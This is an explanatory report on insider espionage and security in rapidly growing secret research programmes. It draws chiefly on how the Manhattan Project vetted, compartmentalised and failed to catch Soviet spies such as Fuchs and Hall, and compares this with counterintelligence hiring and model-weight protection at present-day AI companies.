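# Insider espionage and information security in fast-growing secret research programmes

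## What is insider espionage, and why does rapid growth make it more likely?

Insider espionage occurs when someone an organisation has let in secretly passes protected information to a foreign state or a competitor. Any government or firm with secrets faces this problem. It is most serious in research programmes that must stay secret while hiring thousands of people in a few years, because they could hire a spy among the people they need to do the work.

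The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Comparing it with other secret work of the Second World War, and with the American intelligence agencies that expanded after September 2001, helps show how typical it was. The present-day cases are companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models or the chips for them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. These firms recruit openly and sell to the public, but the head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on state-sponsored theft, says foreign states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

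### The basic terms

An insider is a person who has or had authorised access to a programme's premises, systems or information. The word implies neither guilt nor seniority. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, includes a repair person with a badge and people who have since left. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the word only for someone who betrays trust. The neutral sense is more practical, because a programme has to make decisions about everyone it admits long before it can know who will betray its trust.

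The standard example of insider espionage is Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, and gave what he learned to the Soviet Union. A leak is any disclosure to an unauthorised person, careless or deliberate, whether or not a spy is involved. In late 1943, several Tennessee newspapers printed a passing remark by the head of the state's draft service about a local plant making a secret weapon that might end the war. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the work. At the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, someone drove nails through the covering of vital power cables, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. The US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes both incidents. In an AI company, a saboteur might instead poison the training data or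 alter a model's parameters. CISA's latest guidance covers both dangers, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

Leaks are far more common than espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's declassified official history, which records over 1,500 leak cases, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent, but investigators followed them up because a careless remark can look the same as the first trace of a spy. The figures include only what investigators noticed at the time, and they learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war.

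A clearance is an official decision that a person may receive classified information. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer despite his past Communist associations, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person receives only the information their job requires, whatever their rank, and Groves applied this rule to members of Congress. Compartmentalisation builds the same restriction into the organisation by dividing a programme so that each group knows only its own part. The project split up its plant blueprints so that no single reader could learn much about the whole. Counterintelligence is work to detect, mislead or stop hostile intelligence services. The project's agents did some of this work disguised as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers.

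Security clearances control who can join a secret programme. Need-to-know rules and compartmentalisation limit what secret information any one person can take, so they still offer some protection if the programme clears the wrong person. Rapid growth makes all three harder to maintain.

### What growth does to security

In the spring of 1942 the American uranium programme began awarding contracts to industrial firms, planning large plants and hiring a workforce that would grow to tens of thousands. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that these steps were necessary to build a bomb faster but also "tended to weaken security". They did so in several ways, most of which apply equally to a company.

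The most obvious reason is that growth gives more people access. Recruiting thousands of people from every kind of background made it likely that the project would employ some potential spies, however good its clearance procedures were. The risk rises even if new recruits are as loyal as existing staff. It also depends on how much each person can access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company who said that it stored most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Under such an arrangement, each new engineer adds to the number of people who can see every project in the repository. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does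 not contain its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Rapid growth also means less checking per person. A background investigation takes hours of skilled work, and a programme can usually hire engineers faster than it can find investigators. The Manhattan Project gave most employees a routine check and thoroughly investigated only those whose first results looked risky or too thin. AI companies are now recruiting for this kind of work. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and that OpenAI had gone from nine to 22. But OpenAI also planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026), which is one counterintelligence hire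 for every 160 or so additional employees. Nobody has established the right ratio, though a former Secret Service agent now in private security said that demand for experienced people already exceeds supply.

Colleagues also provide an informal check. They may notice unexplained money or a sudden curiosity about other teams' projects, but only if they know what is normal for that person. When a workforce doubles within a year, at least half the staff at the end of that year have been there for less than twelve months. OpenAI's plan implied that at least 44 per cent of its staff would be this new, and Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the average tenure of its US employees at around 16 months. Some of them already know each other, since nearly half of the company's hires over three years came from four large technology firms.

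It would be easy to conclude that the danger lies in planted agents slipping through a crowded front door. Martin and Mercer point the other way: most known insiders who did harm turned after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, what a programme mainly loses when nobody knows the newcomers is the chance to see somebody change. (Known cases probably undercount planted agents, who have prepared in advance not to become known cases.)

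Growth also brings in people whom the programme does not choose. Contractors and suppliers hire their own workers, and the Manhattan Project had thousands of contracts to oversee, with eleven branch intelligence offices spread from New York to Pasadena. Keeping security procedures uniform across so many sites was very difficult. Construction also made secrecy harder to maintain. In 1943, the chemical company Du Pont looked for housing for the thousands of workers it would need at Hanford, the secret plutonium site in Washington state. The search stirred up local resentment, and the resulting rumours and newspaper criticism drew attention to the site.

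Rivals can notice the buildings and equipment of a large programme, and once they know where the work is done, they know where to look for recruits. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them in a public database built from satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts can identify the data halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, though not the chips indoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, says a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would be difficult to conceal, but does not rule it out.

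### Speed against security

Managers could respond by vetting more strictly, checking people's background, contacts and conduct more thoroughly and rejecting more of them. This delays work, because recruits cannot start until they are cleared. It also excludes talented people, often those with the scarcest skills. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A company that rejected everyone with a foreign tie would lose access to much of its field, and some of those people would go to competitors. Lax vetting avoids these problems but lets in more spies. Groves leaned towards speed, saying that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

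A race against a rival is often given as the reason for leaning that way, but the reasoning is incomplete. Suppose that vetting of strictness $s$ causes a delay $D(s)$ and leaves a probability $P(s)$ of a serious theft. If a month of delay costs $c$ and a theft costs $v$, the manager wants the $s$ that makes

$$c\,D(s) + v\,P(s)$$

as small as possible. A race raises $c$, since a lost month may be the whole lead. It raises $v$ as well, since there is now somebody who will put the stolen work to use. If both double, the expected loss doubles and the best level of strictness does not move at all. So urgency alone is no argument for looser vetting. What matters is which of the two costs has risen more, and for AI the cost of theft may be unusually high. A thief with stolen chip designs still has to build the hardware, while stolen AI code can go to work quickly, as the former White House cyber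 official Andrew Grotto pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024).

Managers probably err towards speed, because they see a delay at once and may not discover a theft for years. The accounts from OpenAI fit this. AsiaOne reports that some employees who took security concerns to the leadership came away thinking that it cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These are largely the views of people who had lost the argument, and the company says that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure, a serious commitment that took them away from other work.

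Checks need not be equally strict for everyone, which makes the choice somewhat easier. Just Security proposes simple checks for most employees and rigorous ones for the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards.

### Existence, achievement and method

How much damage a spy can do to a programme depends on what is still secret. A programme may want to conceal its existence, its achievements or its methods, and these secrets tend to get out at different times.

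The first secret a programme loses is usually the fact that it exists. The United States kept even its interest in an atomic bomb top secret until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*. Yet in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that nobody in Britain, America or Germany was publishing on nuclear fission any more, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library. The Manhattan Project was so large that "even the blank spaces it left were conspicuous", writes Wellerstein (2013) in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*. A rival still has to think to ask whether a programme exists, and the captured German physicists seem to have been surprised by Hiroshima. The project's own security officials thought total secrecy unlikely and concentrated on protecting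 scientific concepts, industrial techniques and military aims. The existence of an AI research programme may be easier to hide than that of a bomb programme. Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

An achievement can stay secret only until someone uses or announces the result. Losing that secrecy matters because proof that something can be done justifies spending heavily on it. Stalin already knew of the American project and had authorised a Soviet one in 1942, but *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) describes how the use of the bomb led him to increase the Soviet project's resources massively. An AI company chooses to give up this secrecy whenever it releases a model, so it can hide the achievement only in the months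 before release.

The method is usually the hardest secret for outsiders to learn, because a successful demonstration reveals little about how to repeat it, but this gives no protection against insiders. Fuchs was giving the Soviet Union technical information about the bomb by June 1945, before the public knew it existed. An AI company's methods can leak in more than one way. Model weights are a file that someone has to copy, whereas a researcher can memorise algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for building or training models more effectively. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone can keep algorithmic secrets for long. He argued in 2022 that even with security on the level of Los Alamos, key ideas would get out and rival teams would stay close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that he bases this argument on Soviet spying on the Manhattan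 Project, but a single wartime programme is limited evidence for a general rule.

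## How did the Manhattan Project guard its secrets as it grew?

In late 1942 the Manhattan Project was still largely a plan. By June 1944 it employed 125,310 people. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes this figure from the project's once-secret personnel history. A general history, *The Manhattan Project*, gives a peak of about 130,000, so the usual figure of 125,000 is sound. The other common figure, half a million people in all, is an estimate. A graph in the personnel history shows about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimated that around 485,000 of them came before the end of the war, assuming that the project replaced about 17 per cent of its workers every month, the rate that best reproduced the total. Real turnover varied a lot, and if it was generally heavier after the war, the number of wartime hires would be lower. A labourer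 who quit and later came back may also count twice. Half a million is therefore a fair estimate of wartime hires, but probably a little high as a count of people.

Turnover mattered to security almost as much as size. Monthly turnover among construction crews averaged 20 per cent at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, compared with 6.6 per cent among the staff who ran the Oak Ridge plants. A workforce of 100,000 that loses 17 per cent a month needs 17,000 recruits a month to stay the same size, and somebody must check each one. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Only a tiny share of the project's workers understood the weapon, and much of the security system was meant to keep what they knew from everyone else.

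### From voluntary silence to a security service

Physicists were the first to try to keep atomic research secret. In 1939 refugee scientists urged their American colleagues to censor their own papers on uranium fission, and the Americans at first declined. The outbreak of war changed many minds, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to hold back sensitive work. This was part of the silence that Flyorov noticed in 1942. The group that discovered plutonium at Berkeley in December 1940 sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, which did not print them until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of *Restricted Data*.

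In June 1940 the government's uranium committee came under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Because the NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, it adopted security rules like theirs, which required it to compartmentalise information, classify sensitive material and obtain clearances for all employees. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which took over the uranium work in November 1941, kept the same system and added some protection for industrial plants. These modest arrangements were enough while most of the work took place in university and industrial laboratories.

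The programme's leaders handed it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army was best equipped to keep it secret in wartime. At first the Manhattan District, the Army engineering office that ran the project, had only the small security section usual for such an office and relied on Army intelligence for anything beyond local matters. Army intelligence gave this wider work to Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life. Lansdale visited the Army's regional commands and asked each to choose an officer who would report straight to him, bypassing that officer's own commanding general. He also set up a counterintelligence group in the Pentagon under a deliberately dull cover name, the Investigation Review Branch. The group was formally part of Army intelligence but in practice answered to Groves.

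During 1943 the District built up its own counterintelligence corps and posted agents wherever project work was concentrated, creating the eleven branch offices. A branch officer usually worked out of the local engineer's office and also served as its security officer. He took orders from the District's security chief and stayed in direct contact with Army intelligence in his region.

To save money and free people for work overseas, the War Department ordered a reorganisation from January 1944 that would have divided domestic counterintelligence among the regional commands, along with the files on individuals that the project's investigators considered essential. Lansdale asked for an exemption but did not get one. Groves then moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District and brought Lansdale into his Washington office as his special assistant for security. In February 1944 the District's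 security section became a full division under Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons, who drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the War Department's counterintelligence pool and recruited many civilians. One branch of the division took over the investigation of suspected subversives, which several local offices had handled separately.

The workforce peaked only four months later, so the project was still assembling its security organisation during most of the hiring surge.

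### How clearance worked

According to *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965), everyone connected with the project underwent some investigation, even people in unclassified jobs. The depth depended on access, and Army intelligence looked extensively into anyone who would see secret or top secret information. The security officer for each area read the reports, cleared people with nothing serious against them and dealt with criminal records himself. Doubts about loyalty went to the head of security at Oak Ridge or higher, as did any case that required weighing the evidence against the person's value to the work. People who were refused clearance had no right of appeal. The project found an administrative reason to dismiss them, or moved them to a less sensitive job, and did not publicise the refusal.

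The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) gives a slightly different account, in which the FBI checked every worker for a criminal history or suspicious connections with Axis sympathisers. The two accounts probably describe different checks, with the FBI searching its records on everybody and the Army investigating the people who would have secret access.

Each worker signed a pledge of silence and wore a photographic badge. At Los Alamos, the badge's colour showed what colleagues could tell its wearer, according to a passage Bernstein quotes from *Restricted Data*. Guards wore yellow, which let them into the technical areas but entitled them to no classified information. Clerks and warehouse staff wore blue and could know names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries wore red and could know a great deal about their own job but nothing outside it.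 Scientists wore white, which gave them access to restricted information on a need-to-know basis.

Clearance often took several weeks, and sometimes the FBI had to go back to relatives or former employers. The FBI was also serving the rest of the war effort. Wellerstein notes in a comment below his article that it received about 110,000 requests for name checks a month in 1942 and turned a Washington sports arena into a filing hall for the cards. Such delays were impractical for much of the project's workforce. Hanford's turnover rate implies that construction workers stayed about five months on average, so a check lasting several weeks would have taken up a good part of the job. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, reports that the Civil Service Commission built up such a backlog of investigations that other federal agencies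 came to rely almost exclusively on new employees' signed oaths and affidavits.

The project got around the problem by checking most people lightly and returning to the doubtful ones, typically scientists or technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from a country under Axis control. Their pasts were often hard to investigate from America, and the project often badly needed them. It cleared many of them as what Young calls "calculated risks", then continued to investigate them and kept some under surveillance.

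Others began work before anyone had finished checking them. When Oppenheimer was assembling staff for the bomb work, he wrote a letter recommending three physicists who had "at least the 'two-bit' clearance". He vouched for the character of two of them and said he was sure an investigation would bear him out. Oppenheimer himself had worked on the project since late 1941, but he held only an interim clearance from OSRD when Groves chose him to run Los Alamos in February 1943.

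Congress evidently did not consider the wartime clearances good enough for peacetime. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project at the end of 1946, the law required new investigations of everyone the commission inherited. Those people worked on interim clearances while the FBI investigated them.

### The clearing of Oppenheimer

Groves knew about Oppenheimer's politics when he picked him. In the 1930s Oppenheimer had given money regularly to causes that the Communist Party supported. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law were former members, though he had never joined. A few months after the appointment, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer on the West Coast, was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. Several suspects had links to Oppenheimer. On 29 June 1943 Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may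 still be connected with the Communist Party".

Pash set out three options. Groves could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, or train a deputy to take over. Pash recommended the third, which was to summon Oppenheimer to Washington, explain the Espionage Act to him and tell him that the government knew about his affiliations and would tolerate no leaks. Two counterintelligence agents would then accompany him as bodyguards, officially to protect him from Axis violence, and would also keep watch on him. Pash thought Oppenheimer might be a Communist, but he expected the plan to work without relying on his loyalty, because Oppenheimer would want to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring.

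Groves visited Los Alamos, ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on 15 July and confirmed it in writing a few days later, telling his staff to issue it "irrespective of the information which you have". In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at the 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his clearance, Groves recalled his security officers reporting that they "could not and would not clear him". Groves had read the original evidence himself because he thought a security officer would miss the significance of much of it. He concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal and that the project needed him. Weeks later, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had acted as a go-between for the Soviet Union at Berkeley, but refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. Groves and Pash could each have taken this as support for his own view of Oppenheimer.

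The decision followed Groves's rule that speed came first. When counsel asked in 1954 whether he would still clear Oppenheimer, Groves said no. He took the new Atomic Energy Act to mean that even a 5 or 10 per cent chance of danger was enough to refuse someone, however useful the person might be. His two answers were consistent, because wartime practice weighed the risk of theft against the serious harm of delay, while the later law, as he read it, did not take delay into account.

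Groves's rule is easiest to defend in a case like this one, where a very senior person has read the whole file and the candidate is nearly irreplaceable. It is much harder to apply to thousands of recruits, because the managers who want them tend to call many of them essential.

Later that July, in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves (1943) asked Oppenheimer to stop flying and to take a guard when driving about town. Counterintelligence agents accompanied Oppenheimer and three other leading scientists almost continuously. The agents often served as drivers, which disguised their purpose and reduced the risk of accidents.

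### Need-to-know in practice

The District's regulations divided need-to-know into two rules, one on whether a person could have a piece of classified information and one on how much of it they could have. They also directed managers to organise employees into small teams, where possible, and to forbid each team to inspect or discuss the others' work.

OSRD had applied compartmentalisation mainly to research, but the Army extended it to almost everything, including purchasing. The project divided up the blueprints of its plants and told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms so that no supplier could easily work out what the materials were for. Officials gave code names to sites, materials and well-known scientists. Plutonium became "94", and Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium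 research at Chicago, became "A. H. Comas".

Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and most did not know exactly what their own building produced. Officials at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which separated uranium with giant magnets, made up a plausible but false account of the process and the product. They told employees this story and warned them that it was only to help them do their jobs. The story probably satisfied curiosity better than silence would have, and anyone who repeated it outside would have spread false information. But the secrecy also meant that security staff could not explain what was at stake when they asked people to be careful. Instead, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, through films, handbills, payroll inserts and stickers on telephones.

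The hardest cases were laboratories that needed one another's results. The Army preferred written agreements for these, and anyone who wanted to share something outside an agreement had to apply to the district engineer or to Groves. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to settle what Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. Their test was whether the information would benefit the work at both places. The agreement listed what the laboratories could and could not share, and the forbidden categories included production reactors, military weapons and the timetables of various developments. It also named the people at each end who could take part, and specified whether they should use formal reports, secret letters or visits. The laboratories could discuss the most sensitive or doubtful matters only if Oppenheimer or a designated group leader went to Chicago in person.

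Groves thought such rules made people more efficient as well as more discreet, because they kept everyone focused on their work. Many of the scientists thought the rules slowed the project.

### Free discussion inside the fence

Los Alamos was the main exception. Groves originally wanted to run it as a military laboratory, with the scientists in uniform. Many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly, and Groves gave way, though he reserved the right to militarise it later. Oppenheimer held that physicists working on a bomb had to be able to talk to each other, and in exchange he accepted tight control over contact with the outside world.

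His rules, which the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes, were in place by June 1943. Anyone could read written material if it would help them work more effectively or keep its secrets more easily. The second ground is unusual, and presumably reflects the idea that people guard a secret better when they understand it. There were no rules on conversation, only a general plea to think before speaking. Group leaders could release particular items, and a division leader could give any cleared person general access by recommending it in writing. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists discussed problems from across the project. Groves complained that it ranged too widely. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details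 at Chicago and Oak Ridge and of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed that information.

The controls at the boundary were correspondingly severe. A fence more than nine feet high surrounded the technical area, with alarms and 159 floodlights, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail. They questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about coded puzzles he was sending to his wife, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Security staff reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency, and after that Santa Fe and Albuquerque remained off limits for ordinary trips.

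This arrangement worked well against carelessness and outsiders. It did less to stop a vetted scientist who meant to betray the work, since he could learn about much more than his own task. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, both gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter divisions might have reduced what they could pass on, but both men would still have known whatever their own jobs required.

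### The press

The District's staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might give the project away. That could only limit the damage, so in February 1943 Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, proposed adding atomic energy to the voluntary code under which American editors and broadcasters already avoided certain military subjects. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief feared this might do more harm than good. A request not to mention atomic fission or uranium would reveal to every editor in the country that both were important. The Office of Censorship, the civilian agency that ran the code, insisted there was no other way and sent out the request on 28 June 1943.

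It also persuaded the District that total silence would be conspicuous around Hanford and Oak Ridge, where thousands of people could see the construction. Local papers there could report news such as the Army's land purchases, as long as they did not reveal what the land was for or connect the sites. Los Alamos was isolated enough for officials to try to keep it out of print altogether. Breaches still happened, as in late 1943, when a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state and the wire services picked up the story before the censors got it withdrawn.

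### What the case counts show

Besides the 1,500 leak cases, 200 suspected sabotage cases and 100 suspected espionage cases, the project's official history records that agents carried out over 1,000 general investigations of subversion and corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Groves himself commissioned the history in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, so these figures are the project's own account of its performance.

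These cases show how much work the investigators did and what kind of trouble they usually met, but they are poor evidence of how much information got out, because a case was anything that an investigator looked into. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* retells several from the history. By far the most dangerous of these, though it counted as only one case, involved a file of highly secret plans that an engineer left behind at Penn Station in New York after telephoning his wife. A security agent found it at the information booth. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the country would use the atomic bomb, and added roughly how much uranium it would take. He had worked this out from a lecture at Harvard, technical magazines and guesswork. A religious pamphlet that compared uranium-235 unfavourably with the Holy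 Spirit led to more than one investigation, because preachers borrowed from it and an engineer who read it thought his company should look into uranium.

The official count of 1,200 violations for the entire project is clearly incomplete. Night patrols at Los Alamos, one small site, confiscated about thirty unlocked documents a week, or more than 1,500 a year. The official figure must therefore leave out most minor lapses or group many of them together.

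The sabotage and espionage figures err in opposite directions. Security agents investigated every fire, accident or breakdown without an obvious cause. When the first big magnets failed at Oak Ridge, for example, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. Investigators did not definitely trace any of the roughly 200 suspected sabotage cases to enemy agents, so the count greatly exaggerates the enemy's activity. Copying a document, however, may attract less attention than breaking a machine. The hundred or so espionage cases include suspicions that came to nothing and omit undetected spies, so they do not provide even a rough count of actual espionage.

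The project's own historians made this mistake. They believed that prompt action in each case had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that officials released this sentence later than the rest of the history because they had overlooked it during declassification. Groves had commissioned the history in late 1944, as Soviet espionage at Los Alamos was entering its most productive months.

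## How did Soviet spies get into the Manhattan Project, and why were so few caught?

Historians now know of at least six people who worked on the atomic bomb during the war and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Security officers caught none of them during the war. Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May were physicists on the British side of the project. Theodore Hall was a physics student whom Los Alamos hired from Harvard. David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval were soldiers whom the Army assigned to technical work.

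It took decades to identify them all. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) listed only Fuchs, May and Greenglass as people with access who had definitely spied. It also included Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist in the Canadian part of the project who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but the committee had no proof that he spied before he left. Hall's name came out in 1995, when the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had deciphered in a project called Venona. Koval's came out in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death. Seborer's followed in Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), which pieced his case together from FBI files.

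| Spy | How he got in | Vetting he passed | Access | Why he spied | How and when investigators found him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Joined the British project in 1941 and came to America with its scientists in 1943 | British clearance, which the Americans accepted unchecked | Uranium separation, then bomb theory and most of the work at Los Alamos | Communist conviction | Venona, 1949; he confessed in January 1950 |
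| Alan Nunn May | Joined the British project in 1942 and moved to Montreal in 1943 | British clearance | Reactor research, with three visits to the Chicago laboratory | Communist conviction | A Soviet cipher clerk defected in September 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard | The project's own clearance | Experiments for the plutonium bomb | Ideology and perhaps ego | Venona, around 1950; nobody charged him |
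| David Greenglass | The Army posted him to Los Alamos in 1944 | Army and project checks | Moulds for the bomb's explosive charges | Communist sympathies and some money | His courier's confession, 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | The Army posted him to Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Army and project checks | The bomb's firing circuits and test measurements | Communist conviction | An FBI informant, 1954–55, after he had left the country |
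| George Koval | Soviet military intelligence sent him to America; the Army drafted him and posted him to Oak Ridge | Army and project checks | Radiation safety at Oak Ridge and at a polonium plant in Dayton, Ohio | He was already a Soviet agent | The FBI, in the 1950s, after he had left the country |

### Getting past the checks

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien when war broke out, shipped him to Canada and then let him return. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted help with the theory of the bomb. In a passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Peierls recalled that most competent theoreticians were already busy with something important and that there was "some difficulty about security clearance". According to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), MI5,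 the British security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but Peierls vouched for him and he got his clearance.

The main evidence against Fuchs came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, which had named him as a Communist. According to the Joint Committee, the British knew this in 1941 but could not check it. The report was correct, but they also had good reason to distrust a Nazi claim about a refugee from the Nazis.

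When Fuchs moved to New York in late 1943, the British assured the Manhattan District in writing that he was loyal. The District did not ask for evidence, because Britain was a sovereign nation. By then he had been spying for about two years. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says he first approached the Russians in late 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, through an exiled German Communist. From 1942 he regularly met a Soviet agent in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and handed over documents. The National Counterintelligence Center, following the Army's older history, says he first passed information in June 1945, but that can only be the date of one delivery. Fuchs was already an active spy when the Americans admitted him, so nothing they did to keep their own staff loyal could have helped.

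Britain gave the same kind of assurance about May, who had been a devoted but secret Communist before the war. Soviet officers at the embassy in Ottawa already knew about his politics and his job when they approached him. He gave them a written report on atomic energy and samples of two kinds of uranium, probably from the Chicago laboratory. He may not have needed to hide his politics. Kassimeris and Price found that Britain gave wartime clearance to a significant number of scientists with Communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime.

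The three soldiers came in through the Army's search for drafted men with technical training, despite personal or family ties to Communism or the Soviet Union. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16. Seborer's brothers and sister all moved towards the Communist Party, and the family had links to several people who worked for Soviet intelligence. Koval was born in Iowa, but he had spent eight years in the Soviet Union and trained there as an agent.

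Seborer's later career suggests that a closer look would have raised doubts about him, at least. In 1949 the commander of a Navy research laboratory where he worked recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board asked for more investigation, and the laboratory eventually decided that it could keep him. He transferred to a Navy office in Washington, where he was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and he resigned in 1951. The Navy was worried only about his associations, and nobody suspected him of espionage.

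Vetting was least likely to have stopped Hall, who was only 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union and had very little past to investigate. He, May and Greenglass all began spying after they had joined, which fits the general finding that most harmful insiders turn against their organisation after joining it. Koval is the only clear case of an agent whom a foreign service had trained and sent before he joined, although Fuchs was also already a spy when he joined the American project.

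### Why they did it

Communism was the main motive. Fuchs said he decided to inform Russia when he learned the purpose of his work. He said he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" at the time, and he also believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. May seems to have reasoned that Russia was an ally and that scientists ought to share their results.

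In the 1990s Hall said he had spied out of concern for the balance of power. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that this was his only motive as a teenager and suspects that ego played a large part. Hall himself came close to admitting that it did.

Money was a minor motive for the spies. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their agents mainly to make them vulnerable to blackmail later. Greenglass took $850 in all, and the Joint Committee thought money may have been a distinct factor only for him. The committee's staff also speculated about the spies' lack of liberal arts education and their wish to reorder the world like a laboratory. That description would fit many physicists who never spied, so it doesn't help much in identifying those who did.

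Fuchs's colleagues noticed nothing wrong, and he had a reputation for following the security rules scrupulously. He later said he kept his friendships and his spying in separate mental compartments so that he could be at ease with people without fear of giving himself away. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called him one of its most valuable members and said that if he was a spy, "he played his role absolutely perfectly".

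### What counterintelligence caught during the war

The project's agents did find Soviet espionage at Berkeley and Chicago. In both places they or the FBI were already watching someone outside the laboratory.

By February 1943, the FBI and the Army's West Coast command knew that the Soviet Union was getting information from Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. They traced the leak to October 1942, when a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member at the laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. Employees passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. In April, investigators learned that a senior Soviet embassy official had given a West Coast Communist leader money for espionage. The laboratory dismissed the suspects. The Army then drafted those it could and kept them under observation in harmless postings.

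In 1944 the project also dismissed a Berkeley scientist who had met Soviet consular officials and apparently told them about reactors and the newly arrived British team.

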